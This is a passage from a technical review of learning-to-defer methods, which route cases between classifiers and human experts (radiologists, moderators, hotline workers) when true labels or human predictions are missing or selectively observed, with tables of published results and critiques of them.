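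The proposed remedy is to start with better weights. A matching score between 0 and 1 describes how well each expert suits each category of input, and the deferrer's first weights are proportional to it. In the dialect example, a score of 1 for suitable moderators and 0.2 for the others cuts the starting gap from 25 points to about 16. A score of 0 for the others removes it. (The paper's lower limit on the gap, half the score of the unsuitable experts, is too high. If everyone scores 1, it gives 50 points instead of 25.)

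An organisation might get the scores from a survey of its moderators' dialects or from its employees' fields of expertise. Keswani and colleagues also suggest, but do not test, labelling a small set of posts by hand and setting an expert's score for a new post to the new post's average similarity to the posts that the expert got right. A hospital with several radiologists could use its 2,000 confirmed diagnoses in the same way to find out whom to trust on which X-rays, before using the radiologists' readings to train the rest of the system.

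The first experiment had two simulated experts and two clusters of points. A classifier could separate the two labels in the orange cluster but could only guess in the blue one, where the labels were random. One expert was always right on orange points and right on 20% of blue ones, and the other was the reverse. With matching scores of 0.6 for the better expert and 0.4 for the worse one, the system reached an accuracy of 0.92. With equal scores, it reached only 0.60, the same as choosing an expert at random.

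The 0.92 came from a single run and depended on how the system used the scores. A variant that gradually phased the scores out during training reached at most about 0.75. The experts were also unusually easy to tell apart, because each was perfect exactly where the other was usually wrong.

The second experiment used 25,000 Twitter posts, labelled as offensive or not, and 40 simulated moderators. Thirty were better at standard English and ten at African-American English. Their accuracy ranged from about 61% to 100% in their better dialect and was 30 points lower in the other. Only two moderators were suitable for each dialect, according to the matching scores. Over 20 repetitions, the two variants averaged 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a random committee of five. In the dialect with lower accuracy, they reached 0.72 and the committee reached 0.66.

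The paper reports lower accuracy on standard English, but it seems to have swapped the dialect names. With these moderators, a random committee should be right on about 88% of posts in standard English and 66% in African-American English.

The 2021 method requires every expert's prediction for every case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this is hard to meet in practice, because members of a real team rarely check each other's work, and having all n members review every case would cut the number of cases the team could handle to 1/n. Most X-ray archives, for example, would have one reading per image.

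### Consensus labels from several annotators

When several people have labelled each case, the simplest consensus label is the majority vote. If three radiologists each misread 20% of X-rays and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 10%.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, trained a system called LECOMH using consensus labels in place of true ones. They first trained a classifier on one human label per image, using methods designed for noisy labels. They then used a published method called CROWDLAB to combine the classifier's prediction with all the human labels for each image, which gave a consensus label and a confidence score. They trained two more networks on the consensus labels of images that scored above 0.5. One sets how many humans to consult on each image, from none to three, and the other combines their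 answers with the classifier's prediction. A penalty for each consultation controls the humans' workload.

The first stage gives good evidence that human predictions can train a classifier. On CIFAR-10, with one real person's label for each of 50,000 training images, the classifier reached 97.4% accuracy on test images with known true labels, compared with 95.1% for a single human labeller. With simulated labels that were wrong half the time, the classifier still reached 95.9%. The simulated errors depended on the image, so the result did not require errors that depend only on the class.

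A good classifier can also improve the consensus. When half the labels were wrong, the majority vote of three gave the correct label for 69% of training images and CROWDLAB for 98%. On chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, each method was right on 94%.

The next table compares accuracy when the classifier answers half the cases alone. Chaoyang is a set of colon tissue images that three pathologists labelled. The fourth column gives the best result among seven deferral methods, which started from the same kind of noisy-label classifier.

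| Dataset | One human | Classifier alone | Best deferral method | LECOMH, one human | LECOMH, up to three humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, real labels | 95.1% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, half the labels wrong | 49.3% | 95.9% | 74.3% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| Chaoyang | 92.5% | 82.4% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 88.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 94.6% |

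The largest gap, in the second row, comes mostly from the fixed workload. A deferral system that must send half its cases to someone who is wrong half the time can reach only about 75% accuracy, even if it makes no other mistakes. When each method could choose its own workload, the best deferral method and LECOMH both reached 96.1%.

The share of cases that the classifier answers alone also doesn't measure how much human effort the other cases take. When the classifier answers half the cases alone, LECOMH can consult three people on each of the rest, which comes to as many as 1.5 human answers per case overall, while a deferral system uses 0.5. When LECOMH can consult only one person, its lead over the best deferral method shrinks from 6.9 points to 0.3 on Chaoyang and from 4.6 to 1.6 on the chest X-rays. This one-human version is the closest to the imaginary hospital, but it still learned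 from consensus labels that required three annotators.

### Judging annotators by their own consensus

Using a majority vote as the true label makes the voters look more accurate than they are. If three radiologists chose between two diagnoses by flipping coins, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time. If each instead erred independently on 20% of X-rays, each would appear to be right on 84% rather than 80%. A rejector trained on the majority vote would therefore tend to defer too often. Copying a single reading into the diagnosis field causes a more severe form of the same problem.

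The same problem affects the medical results in the table. Zhang and colleagues write that they used the majority vote as the true label when testing on Chaoyang and the chest X-rays. But they list the majority vote's accuracy as 99.6% and 94.1%, which would be 100% if so, and it is therefore unclear which labels they used. If they did use the majority vote, a system could score well by asking all three annotators and returning the majority answer. The CIFAR-10 results do not have this weakness because their test labels came from outside the group of annotators.

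The supposedly true labels in deferral studies can come from the same people as the human predictions. In a benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues, the target for about 4,000 chest X-rays is a consensus of several annotators, and the human prediction is that of one of these annotators, picked at random.

### Choosing a particular expert at a set workload

LECOMH and its successor, LECODU, pick humans at random, as if they were interchangeable. LECODU can also leave a decision entirely to the humans. CL2DC, introduced by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (AAAI 2026), chooses a specific expert instead. For each case, it can let the classifier answer alone, defer to one expert, or merge that expert's answer with the classifier's, which makes seven options when there are three experts. Training compares the result of each option with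 a CROWDLAB consensus label and shifts probability towards the options with lower loss.

Without a constraint on workload, this training would send almost every case to a human, because the experts are usually more accurate than the classifier. CL2DC therefore adds a penalty whenever the classifier's average probability of answering alone falls below a target, and changes the penalty's weight during training. Many earlier studies set the workload after training, by ranking all test cases and sending the top share to humans. A hospital cannot do this when patients arrive one at a time. Evaluating systems this way can also mislead, because it gave clearly different accuracy curves for CL2DC systems trained for different workloads.

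The AAAI paper shows accuracy at each workload only as curves, but the preprint of the same title by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gives the average accuracy over the whole range of workloads:

| Dataset | Experts | Deferral to several experts | LECODU | CL2DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3 simulated | 78.8% | 81.2% | 88.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 2 simulated | 89.6% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
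| Galaxy Zoo (galaxies) | 2 simulated | 92.4% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Chaoyang | 3 real | 87.9% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 real | 90.1% | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| MiceBone (bone tissue) | 8 real | 82.3% | 82.5% | 85.3% |

CL2DC had its largest lead, 7.7 points, on CIFAR-100, where choosing the right expert matters most. Each simulated expert was perfect on about a third of the groups of categories and wrong half the time on the rest. With real annotators, the lead over the next best method was between 1.0 and 2.8 points. The test labels again came from the majority vote, so the 99% accuracy that one of the Chaoyang pathologists appears to have shows only that the other two rarely outvoted that pathologist.

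Some of CL2DC's gain comes from merging answers, which is not part of learning to defer. A version that could defer but not merge averaged 84.1% on MiceBone and 92.4% on Galaxy Zoo, about 1.2 points below the full method on each. It scored 1.7 points higher than the older deferral method on MiceBone and the same on Galaxy Zoo.

*L2CU* (2026) also avoids true labels, but by a different method. It covers people who did not take part in training, whereas LECODU and similar methods do not.

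### What these designs can show

The studies differ in how closely their data resemble an archive with one reading per case and a few confirmed diagnoses.

| Study | Humans | Human answers per training case | True labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerrigan and colleagues | real | one | many for the classifier; none to about 5,000 for the combination |
| Keswani and colleagues | simulated | one from every expert | none |
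| LECOMH | real and simulated | three | none |
| CL2DC | real and simulated | two to eight | none |

Simulated experts are useful for checking whether a method can find a known pattern of strengths. They are weak evidence about how often such patterns occur, because the researchers chose the patterns. CL2DC's lead was much larger with the most specialised simulated experts than with any real ones. Keswani and colleagues wanted to test their method on real people but found no suitable public dataset, because most do not include individual annotators' decisions or backgrounds.

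The consensus methods also rely on having several answers per case. With three, a system can use the disagreements between annotators to estimate who is reliable. With one, it can compare the radiologist only with the classifier, as EM does in the experiments of Kerrigan and colleagues. Those experiments use real people and one answer per case, but their classifiers had far more true labels than the hospital has.

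None of the studies varies the number of true labels while keeping the human predictions fixed, or adds human predictions to a small, fixed set of true labels. Kerrigan and colleagues come closest. They plot error curves for both versions of their method, but each additional human prediction comes with a true label in the first curve and without one in the second, so neither curve shows what 98,000 readings would add to 2,000 diagnoses.

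## Experiments where true labels are plentiful and human predictions are few

In most experiments on learning to defer with incomplete data, every case has a true label but only some have a human prediction, the reverse of the X-ray archive. A newly hired radiologist, for instance, has no past readings at the hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* lists the need for a human prediction on every training case among the main limitations of learning to defer. Having all the true labels also makes these data easier to work with, because the classifier can train on every case.

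Some methods require even less from the human. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) needs no expert annotations on the training images. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), the system receives feedback on correctness only for the expert it defers to.

These experiments are still relevant to the archive. They test how many cases with both a human prediction and a true label a rejector needs to learn where the human makes mistakes, when all the other cases have true labels.

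### Filling in the human's errors

The surrogate loss of Mozannar and Sontag depends on the human prediction only through whether it equals the true label. To use cases without a human prediction, they therefore had to guess only whether the human would be right, not what the human would answer. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the fully observed cases to predict from the image whether the human errs.
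2. Use this model to mark every other case "right" or "wrong".
3. Train the classifier and rejector jointly on all the cases, using the marks where the human prediction is missing.

They tested it with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that had only a true label. The human predictions came from the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10H, again with one label drawn at random per image. They used half of these images as fully observed training cases and half for testing, over ten random splits. The simulated human was right on 95.2% of images.

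The two-step baseline trained the model on the 50,000 images, then fine-tuned it on the 5,000 fully observed ones, without filling in the missing human predictions. The staged baseline trained a classifier on the 50,000 images and a separate model of the human on the 5,000, then deferred when the human seemed more likely than the classifier to be right.

| Method | System accuracy | Share of cases the classifier answered | Classifier's accuracy on those cases | Human's accuracy on the rest |
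|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in errors | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Two-step | 96.0% | 60.8% | 98.1% | 92.8% |
| Staged | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% | 90.9% |

The staged system was about as accurate as the human alone and saved four-fifths of the human's work. The other two did better, but filling in the errors added only 0.26 percentage points to the two-step result, about as much as the results varied between splits. A large gain would have been surprising, because the filled-in marks come from a model trained on the same 5,000 cases, which contain only about 240 human mistakes, so they add no new information about the human.

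Marking the human only as "right" or "wrong" also discards the probability of an error. Suppose the human is wrong on 30% of a certain kind of image and the classifier on 20%. The classifier should answer, but a model that predicts the more likely outcome marks the human as right on all of these images, so the filled-in data favour deferring. Using the predicted probability of an error instead would avoid this.

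Charusaie and colleagues analysed a similar method and showed that each wrong mark adds at most one error to the system's training loss. Their guarantee assumes that some rule predicts the human's errors exactly from the input. This assumption fails if, for example, the human is wrong on an unpredictable 30% of similar images.

### When staged learning overtakes joint learning

Charusaie and colleagues also compared staged and joint learning on CIFAR-10 while varying the share of the training images that had a human prediction. Their simulated expert was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed at random on the rest, so its overall accuracy was 55%. The classifier and rejector were small neural networks. Staged learning trained its classifier on every image, while joint learning used only the images with a human prediction. A third method pretrained the joint model on the true labels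 before training it to defer.

Staged learning beat joint learning when fewer than half of the images had a human prediction. Pretraining improved joint learning, but staged learning still did better when human predictions were scarce. This ranking agrees with Proposition 1, although the proposition requires networks that can represent the best possible classifier, and these networks were probably too small to do so.

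An earlier experiment by Mozannar and Sontag suggests that the advantage came from the extra true labels rather than from staging. They used the same kind of expert, but both methods trained on the same fully observed images. With 2,000 images, the joint system was right on 70.1% of test cases and the staged system on 62.3%. The joint system relied more on the expert while its classifier was weak. Its classifier answered 36% of cases, compared with 73% for the staged system's.

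The imaginary hospital is closer to this second experiment, because it has 2,000 confirmed diagnoses and no others.

### How few human predictions are enough

Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, developed a method that produces a complete set of human predictions, some real and some artificial, for any deferral algorithm to use. It also has three steps:

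1. Train a network to predict the true label on all cases, and use its internal features as a compact description of each image. This is the embedding.
2. Train a small model on the embedding to predict whether the expert is right. It learns from the few real predictions and, through semi-supervised learning, from the other images.
3. Create an artificial prediction for every remaining case. If the model predicts that the expert is right, copy the true label. Otherwise, pick one of the wrong labels at random.

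The semi-supervised part of the second step used two published algorithms, FixMatch and CoMatch. In FixMatch, the model labels the images it is confident about and then learns to give the same labels to heavily distorted versions of them. CoMatch also uses similarities between images.

The first test used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 narrow categories grouped into 20 broad ones, and the task was to name the broad category. One simulated expert always classified images from 60 of the narrow categories correctly, another did so for 90, and both guessed on the rest. Training with the surrogate loss of Mozannar and Sontag and six actual expert predictions per broad category, or 120 for 40,000 training images, gave about 99% of the accuracy obtained with all 40,000 predictions.

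The second test used 2,350 chest X-rays that a real radiologist had checked for airspace opacity. With twelve of the radiologist's readings, each of three deferral algorithms reached about 99% of its accuracy with the full data. With only four readings, the systems were still more accurate than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

Twelve readings give little information about where a radiologist goes wrong, because someone who is right on 90% of X-rays makes only about one mistake in 12. Hemmer and colleagues score the second step with a measure that combines precision and recall, and a model that always answered "right" would score about 92% for such a radiologist. Their model with FixMatch scored 92.3% with eight readings and 92.6% with 12, with almost no variation between five runs, so it may have marked nearly every reading as right. If so, the result shows that the deferral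 algorithms did not need a detailed picture of this radiologist's mistakes, not that 12 readings can provide one.

The embedding had a clearer benefit. Without it, FixMatch scored only 59.4% with eight readings. Semi-supervised training mattered less as the number of real predictions grew. With 5,000 predictions on CIFAR-100, an ordinary classifier trained on the embedding scored 89.2% for the weaker expert, while FixMatch on the same embedding scored 87.0%.

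Artificial predictions could also make a system less fair if they match the expert's own less closely for some patients. On the X-rays, the artificial predictions increased differences in accuracy between age groups by an average of 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the deferral algorithm. Differences between men and women shrank with two of the algorithms and grew slightly with the third. Hemmer and colleagues found no systematic increase in bias.

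### Profiles of many experts

Under this method, a hospital with dozens of radiologists would need a separate model for each. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, by Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, uses one model for all of them. An encoder turns a few of an expert's past decisions, together with the true labels, into a profile. The model combines the profile with a new image to predict whether that expert would be right, then creates artificial predictions as Hemmer and colleagues do. The trained system can adapt to an expert who was not in the training data by computing a profile from that person's past decisions.

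The experiments used ten simulated experts, each always correct on about four-fifths of the classes and guessing on the rest. Half of the experts in the final test were new to the system, which received 50 past decisions from each. The next table gives results for the two best versions of the system, trained with about 100 real predictions per expert.

| Dataset | Classifier alone | Expert alone | System |
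|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 82.0% | 88.8–89.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.1–93.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.8% | 86.9% | 92.9% |

The classifiers were deliberately weak, because a modern network would make almost no mistakes on these images and would rarely need to defer. Each expert was either reliable or guessing on a whole class, so a few examples per class could show which. Because all the training images had true labels, it was simple to extend the pattern to the rest of the class.

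The gains depended on having a strong expert. With experts who were perfect on only two CIFAR-10 classes, the two best versions were 0.9 and 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the classifier alone. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that the few real predictions must be consistent, because a single unusual mistake can distort the profile.

### Errors that cannot be predicted case by case

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, by Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, treats missing human predictions as hidden variables. It uses expectation-maximisation, as Kerrigan and colleagues did, but they hid the true label and Nguyen and colleagues hide the human's answer. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

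1. For each image, estimate the probability of every possible missing answer, and the probability that each expert or the classifier is the right choice for that image. This step uses the true label.
2. Refit the models of the experts, the classifier and the rejector to the known answers and these probabilities.

The method keeps probabilities instead of choosing one artificial answer. It also trains all its parts together, so a poor guess about an expert early in training can still change, whereas a two-phase method passes the guess to the deferral system unchanged.

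The experiments removed a random share of each expert's answers. One comparison method ignored any expert whose answer was missing, and another filled in the missing answers with a FixMatch model of each expert. Both are identical to the method being tested when no answers are missing. The scores below are average accuracies over the whole range of workloads.

| Dataset | Answers missing | Ignore the gaps | Fill in with FixMatch | Hidden variables |
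|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated experts | none | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| | 30% | 72.8% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| | 70% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| Chaoyang, 2 pathologists | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| | 30% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
| | 70% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| MiceBone, 8 annotators | none | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| | 30% | 79.7% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| | 70% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% |

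On CIFAR-100, filling in the missing human predictions worked worse than ignoring the gaps. The simulated experts were wrong on a random half of the images in ten of the 20 broad categories, so two nearly identical images could get different answers. FixMatch relies on similar images having similar labels. Filling in worked well in Hemmer and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, but there the narrow category determined whether the expert knew the answer or guessed.

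The two results are not directly comparable. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, their FixMatch baseline predicts the expert's answer instead of whether the expert is right, and they do not mention an embedding trained on true labels. The baseline may therefore be weaker than Hemmer and colleagues' full method.

The results on real annotators are harder to interpret, because some scores rose when answers were removed. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete MiceBone data, for instance, a simple system favoured the annotator who had been most accurate on the training images, but it favoured a different one when 70% of the answers were missing.

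A rejector can use an expert's error rate without predicting each mistake. If an expert is wrong on a random half of the images in a category, the rejector only needs an estimate of 50% for that category. The rate must be predictable from the input, and the method must preserve it instead of rounding it to "right" or "wrong".

### When the true label is the missing part

All of these methods use the true labels of the incomplete cases to train the classifier. Several also use them to build the features that predict the human's errors, or to create the artificial predictions. A hospital with 98,000 readings and no diagnoses for them would first have to guess the diagnoses, and a wrong guess does more damage than a wrong guess about the human. With two possible diagnoses, one wrong guess has these effects:

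| | True label known, human's error guessed | Reading known, diagnosis guessed: human and classifier disagree | Reading known, diagnosis guessed: human and classifier agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's apparent result | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Human's apparent result | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Comparison between them | off by one error | off by two errors | correct |

Suppose again that the radiologist is wrong on 30% of X-rays and the classifier on 10%. If the true labels are known and the radiologist's predictions are guessed, the guesses would have to be wrong on at least 20% of cases to hide the classifier's advantage. If the true labels are guessed instead, wrong guesses on only 10% of cases can hide it, provided that they all fall where the radiologist and classifier disagree and favour the radiologist. Wrong guesses where the two agree do not affect the comparison, but they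 still give the classifier wrong labels to learn from.

Filling in the diagnoses is also circular. If there are two possible diagnoses and the radiologist and the classifier disagree, guessing the true diagnosis means guessing which of them is right. A model that could do this well on the 98,000 cases could itself serve as the rejector. Training a second rejector on its guesses would add no information unless the unlabelled cases improved the guesses, for example by revealing clusters.

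Suppose Charusaie and colleagues had kept their expert's answers for every image in their experiment but hidden most of the true labels. Using those answers as labels would mislabel 45% of the images, all from the five classes on which the expert guesses, which are the classes the classifier should take over.

A more careful learning method could detect that the expert's answers are consistent on some kinds of image and scattered on others. The objects in CIFAR-10 are usually clear, so scattered answers suggest guessing, and a few true labels could confirm that the consistent answers are right. The method could then learn when to defer. It still could not tell apart the five classes on which the expert guesses, because the guesses follow the same pattern on all of them. The classifier could learn to distinguish those classes only from the fully observed cases.

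In this example, the cases without a true label help the rejector more than the classifier. This benefit depends on the images being clear. On X-rays, scattered readings may mean that the disease is uncertain, as in the earlier example of sharp and blurred images. Consistent mistakes are also a problem, because an expert who calls every truck a car looks reliable. If all the images have true labels, a few trucks that also have the expert's answers reveal the mistake, and the labels identify every other truck. In an archive with only the expert's answers, the learner would also have to tell trucks from cars by their appearance.

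Both data patterns therefore require that the human's error rate be predictable from the input. A few dozen fully observed cases can be enough to learn that error rate, but only if the hospital has good features from another source. It could train these features on its 98,000 readings, as in the weak-label procedure of Robinson and colleagues, or start from a public collection. For their X-ray test, Hemmer and colleagues started with a network pretrained on the public CheXpert collection, but then trained the embedding further on true labels.

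The training set in that X-ray test had roughly 1,900 images. Hemmer and colleagues compared their method with a system trained on complete data, which therefore had slightly fewer fully observed cases than the imaginary hospital has. The hospital could train such a system without its other 98,000 readings, and any method that uses those readings would have to outperform it.

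## Records of real decisions, where true labels are missing for a reason

So far, the imaginary hospital's 2,000 confirmed diagnoses could have come from any of its 100,000 patients. In a real archive, the radiologist's decisions would largely determine which patients have a confirmed diagnosis, because hospitals order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays look suspicious. Similarly, a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge grants bail. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels.

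### What the missing labels hide

Suppose the hospital tests every patient who the radiologist thinks has pneumonia and sends everyone else home. It then buys a classifier that disagrees with her on 1,000 patients.

| | Patients | True label on record? | Radiologist right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads pneumonia, classifier predicts healthy | 400 | yes | 300 | 100 |
| She reads healthy, classifier predicts pneumonia | 600 | no | 150 | 450 |
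| All disagreements | 1,000 | | 450 | 550 |

The hospital's record contains the radiologist's false alarms but none of her misses. The hospital sees only the first row, where she beats the classifier 300 to 100, so it would defer to her. Deferring to her would produce 550 errors on these patients, compared with 450 if the classifier decided.

More labels of the same kind would not help, because her measured error rate on disagreements would settle at 25%, while her true rate is 55%. The bounds in earlier sections do not apply here, however large n_l is, because they assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the patients the system will serve.

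A classifier trained on these labels learns how likely the outcome is among people whom an expert already suspected, not among everyone with the same features (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

### Why reweighting often fails

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to weight it. If the hospital tests half of one kind of patient and a tenth of another, each tested patient counts as two in the first group and ten in the second. This works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. If judges release none of them, there are no outcomes to weight.

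Reweighting also requires that, among patients with the same x, the decision is unrelated to the true label. This is awkward for learning to defer, because it holds only when the radiologist knows nothing relevant beyond x, in which case she cannot beat the best possible classifier.

### One decision per call at a child-abuse hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using agreement among experts to fill in missing labels. If nearly all experts would make the same decision on a kind of case, the method treats that decision as the true label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2021) developed the idea further, and a later version added Vincent Jeanselme as an author.

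The data come from the child-maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year and can investigate roughly 40% of them. The study covers 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county gave its staff a computer-generated risk score. For each call, x contains more than 800 variables about the family, and m is one worker's decision whether to investigate. The label y records whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within 730 days. This label is available only for investigated calls.

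Even where y is available, it does not fully capture what the workers are trying to predict. They look for any child at risk, and many of these children need help but not removal from home. If a worker sends an investigator to such a family, the decision counts as a mistake under y. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this mismatch the construct gap. A rejector trained on y would learn to distrust the workers on these cases.

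Each call has only one decision, so the method can't compare different workers' decisions on the same call. Instead, it trains a model to predict the decision from x and selects the calls for which the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. If those probabilities are accurate, workers made the predicted decision on at least 95% of the selected calls. This holds even if the model has the wrong form, because a poor model only finds fewer such calls. The guarantee applies only to the average, so workers could be unanimous on 90% of the selected calls and evenly split on the other 10%.

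This would be enough to show agreement between workers if calls reached them at random, but a worker's shifts determine which calls she takes. If one worker handles most of the late-night calls and always makes the same decision, her decisions could look like a consensus.

### Influence functions

An influence function measures how much a model's prediction would change if training gave slightly more weight to some cases. Here, those cases are all the calls that one worker handled.

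Suppose workers declined to investigate 190 of 200 similar calls, so the model predicts "do not investigate" with 95% probability. This could happen in two ways:

- Ten workers each took 20 calls and declined 19. Giving any one of them more weight does not change the prediction.
- A night worker took 190 calls and declined them all, while ten colleagues took one call each and investigated it. Giving the night worker's calls 10% more weight raises the prediction to 95.4%. Giving the colleagues' calls 10% more weight lowers it to 94.5%.

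Retraining the model for every worker would be slow, so the method calculates the effect of a very small change in weight from the trained model:

influence of worker k on the prediction for x = −(1/n_k) · ∇p(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ_i

Here n_k is the number of calls the worker handled, and the sum runs over those calls. Each ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on one call with respect to the model's parameters. H contains the second derivatives of the total loss over all the data, and measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. ∇p(x) converts a change in the parameters into a change in the prediction. In the second case above, the influence is 0.00025 for the night worker and −0.00475 for each colleague.

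De-Arteaga and colleagues then check how widely the influence is spread across workers. For each call, they rank the workers by the size of their influence and take the average rank, weighted by influence. The result is 1 if one worker has all the influence and 16.5 if the hotline's 32 workers share it equally. They set the threshold at 4, the value for seven workers with equal shares. They also require at least 80% of the influence to point in the same direction.

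The test relies on the model generalising from one kind of call to another. If the night worker had taken all 200 calls and the model treated them separately from the rest, giving her more weight would change nothing, so her decisions would look like a consensus. If the model shares parameters across calls, her colleagues' decisions on other calls can show that she is unusual.

### Merged labels, a hybrid model and deferral

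The simplest way to use the selected calls is to train a model with the worker's decision as the label where workers agree and the placement outcome as the label elsewhere. A hybrid model instead combines predictions, using the model of the workers' decisions where they agree and a model of placements elsewhere. A deferral system gives a worker the calls on which workers agree and specialises its classifier in the rest.

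To compare the methods, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured precision, the share of the highest-scoring investigated calls that had a given outcome. Besides placement, they used two outcomes that no model had seen in training: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. They plot the precision values without listing them, but describe the pattern when each model selects the top quarter of calls:

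| Model | Placement | Substantiation and services |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on placements | high | low |
| Trained on workers' decisions | much lower | much higher |
| Trained on merged labels | about the same as the first | considerably higher than the first |

The hybrid model performed worse than merged labels. The paper gives no separate results for deferral because deferral performed much like the hybrid. This is unsurprising, because the system defers calls on which a model can already predict the workers' decisions, so asking them adds little. Workers are more useful on calls where they know something that isn't in the record, and their decisions on those calls are harder to predict. The deferral rule also doesn't compare the worker's accuracy with the classifier's.

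The evaluation also has selective labels, since it covers only investigated calls. It cannot measure how well any model ranks the calls that workers turned away.

The improvement also may not have come from the calls without a true label. In the 2018 experiments, De-Arteaga and colleagues could confidently predict many decisions to investigate but few decisions not to. Filling in the missing labels did not change overall accuracy on the real data. Most of the later gain therefore probably came from changing the labels of investigated calls where workers saw a risk but no placement followed.

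### How selective labels affect learning to defer

De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. They used vital signs from real emergency patients and simulated 20 experts who decide which patients get priority. A patient needs priority if they are admitted to hospital, are old or have severe pain, but the models learn only from whether patients were admitted.

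Each number in the next table is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who needs priority above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first number in each pair is for when the admission outcome is available for every patient, and the second is for when it is available only for patients the experts prioritised. The deferral method is an early one by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel.

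| Simulated experts | Trained on admissions | Learning to defer | Merged labels | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on one kind of patient | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.58 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| Usually wrong on that kind | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.49 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| One sees 95% of women and turns them all away | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.78 → 0.51 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
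| All of them turn away all women | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.59 | 0.54 → 0.54 |

In the first four rows, selective labels hurt learning to defer more than they hurt any other method. This is probably because the labelled cases are all patients whom an expert prioritised, so the method has no examples of an expert wrongly turning someone away. The comparison with merged labels is less fair, because the deferral method's target is admission rather than the broader need for priority.

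### When everyone shares the same mistake

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. As De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, data on decisions alone cannot test this, because experts who share a prejudice also agree. In the last row of the table, every expert turns away all women, and a model trained on the merged labels learns to do the same. Its score falls to 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the model trained on admissions.

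A shared bias does less damage if the experts' decisions still vary. When every simulated expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, merged labels still scored 0.81, because the decisions were too varied to reach the 95% threshold. The influence test also protects against a single biased worker. In an earlier simulation with hotline data, one worker handled all 7,045 calls with a certain feature and overestimated their risk. A model of the workers' decisions put 93% of these calls in its highest-risk quarter, and only 62% of the calls it flagged were truly high-risk. With merged labels, the model flagged 19%, and more than 99% of those were truly high-risk.

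De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the demographic parity gap as a warning sign. This gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people a model flags. An organisation can calculate it without true labels and check how much it changes when the model uses merged labels. In the simulation where all experts turned away all women, the gap shifted by 59 percentage points. But it shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where the method worked, so a moderate change is hard to interpret. A change can be an improvement if the original outcome was a biased measure of need.

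In the hotline data, 40.5% of all calls involved a Black child. Among calls in the top quarter, the share was 48.8% when the model was trained on placements and 50.0% when it was trained on merged labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that merging neither worsens nor reduces racial bias, but the comparison cannot detect a bias that affects both placements and workers' decisions.

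### True labels that depend on the human

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão et al., 2022) raises the broader objection that learning to defer has requirements that are often impossible to meet. One is that the true labels be independent of the human. Selective labels violate this requirement, and so do decisions that change the outcome.

For example, suppose workers investigate 100 families, 60 of which would have a child placed elsewhere if nobody stepped in. If the visits prevent half of these placements, the record shows only 30 placements. The workers appear to have been wrong about 70 families, although they were wrong about only 40. Preventing more placements makes them look less accurate, so a rejector trained on this record would defer to them too rarely.

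Storing the human's decision as the true label causes the opposite error, as when the hospital copied readings into its empty diagnosis fields.

### Fraud review with limited staff

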